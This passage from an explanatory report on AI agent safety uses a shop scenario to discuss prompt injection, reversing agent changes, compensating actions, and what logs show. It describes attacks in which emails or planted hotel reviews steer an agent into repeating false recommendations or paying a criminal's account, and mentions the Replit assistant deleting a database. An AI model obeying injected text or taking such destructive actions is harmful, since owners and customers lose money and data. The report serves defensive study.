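| The agent copies profit margins into a message to Acme | Yes | Acme is not a permitted reader |
| The agent pays the wrong one of Acme's real invoices | Not if the email may supply the invoice number | A false number can have the right form |
| The email determines which planned step comes next | Not if the plan branches on its contents | Both branches were in the plan |
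| Acme learns that cash is short because payments stop | No | Nobody copied any data; Acme drew a conclusion from the agent's actions |
| The owner reads a false summary of the email | No | The policy lets the owner read untrusted text |

Costa and colleagues give the example of an email instructing the quarantined model to return an empty summary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that an attacker planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. The policy allowed this because people may want to read reviews.

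A misleading summary can also undo the protection. If it wrongly states that Acme confirmed its new account by phone, the owner may approve the payment that the software had blocked. The approval request should therefore show that the account came from an email and differs from the one on file.

### Staging changes and taking them back

An agent can also make mistakes with trusted data, such as paying for an order that the shop cancelled, so the shop needs ways to recover. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the outside world.

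Changes are easiest to reverse before they take effect. If the agent edits a copy of the price list, an employee or a program can compare it with the original and then accept or discard it. A transaction accepts or discards a group of changes together. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a run takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions, and otherwise the system reverses its steps or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) stages an agent's file changes this way, and discarding them took a median of 4 milliseconds in 15 trials. Saving every version of a file lets the shop go back even after a change has taken effect, although restoring an old price list also removes any correct edits made since.

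Some changes destroy the information needed to reverse them. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds each tool in three parts, which prepare for a change, make it and reverse it. For instance, a tool saves a database's structure and rows before deleting the database. Saving them would have made the Replit assistant's deletion reversible, provided the assistant had no other way to delete data.

If a step has already affected another company's system, the shop may be able to compensate with a further action. *POLAR* (2026) traces this method, called a saga, to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Suppose an agent sends replacement headphones by reserving a pair, charging $15 for express delivery and booking a courier. If the booking fails, the software works backwards, refunding the $15 and then releasing the headphones. The customer still sees a charge and a refund on her statement. Programmers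 can write and test such compensating steps for known tools. In SagaLLM, one of the systems that *POLAR* describes, a language model generates the steps, so they may contain mistakes too.

### Resuming a run from saved outputs

A durable workflow saves the result of each step, including everything the model wrote. If the server crashes after step 6, the software restarts the workflow but reads the first six results from its records instead of calling the model again. The earlier decisions therefore stay the same even if the model samples at random, the arithmetic on the provider's servers is not repeatable, or the provider has since retired the model.

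Restoring an old checkpoint and asking the model again is riskier, because the agent may choose differently. If it paid Acme $1,900 before the crash, it would not remember doing so and might pay the invoice again in two parts. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent may retry.

A record can still miss a payment if the server crashes after the bank has sent the money but before the confirmation arrives. Kravchenko and colleagues note that APPA's record contains only reported outcomes, so a rule against paying twice could fail in this case. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the shop saves before the payment and sends with it. If the bank's software receives the same code twice, it pays only once. If a bank does not offer this, the shop has to check its account before trying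 again.

Engineers can also use saved outputs to test a new version of the scaffold without running the model again. The replay is valid only until the new scaffold would send the model different text, because the saved outputs do not show how the model would have responded to that text.

### Payments and disclosures

Some actions have no reliable way back:

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
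|---|---|---|
| Changing a price list | Restore the old version | Sales at the wrong price |
| Reserving goods | Release them | A customer who found the item sold out |
| Paying a criminal | Ask for the money back | The whole loss |
| Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | None | The stranger knows the address |

Few systems can reverse effects outside the agent, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group.

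The order of actions also affects how much the shop can recover. *CoAgent* marks external emails and payments as unrecoverable and delays them until the agents ahead in its order have finished. The shop can make payment the last step of a workflow and hold outgoing emails for an hour. A delay helps only if a person or a check is likely to notice a mistake in that time. Tools that only read can also do harm, since a web search discloses its search terms to another company.

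### What a log can establish

If the agent pays a criminal, the shop can use the log to see which texts the model received, what it wrote, which calls the software allowed and what the tools returned. With information-flow labels, the shop can also trace the account number to the email. The shop should compare the log with its bank statement, because a tool may report an outcome wrongly or not at all.

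None of this establishes why the model requested the payment. The email came before the request, but the model might have made the same request without the suspicious sentence. Labels do not show the cause either, because they mark everything that could have influenced a value, whether or not it did. The model's written reasoning, if the log includes it, is only partial evidence.

As with a disputed refusal, an engineer can disconnect the tools and run the case repeatedly with and without the sentence. If the agent asks to pay the new account in 30 of 50 runs with the sentence and 2 of 50 without it, the sentence clearly makes the payment more likely in this case. She still does not know what in the model's training made it respond that way, or which other sentences would have the same effect. If the provider has retired the model, she can replay the saved outputs but can no longer run the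 experiment.
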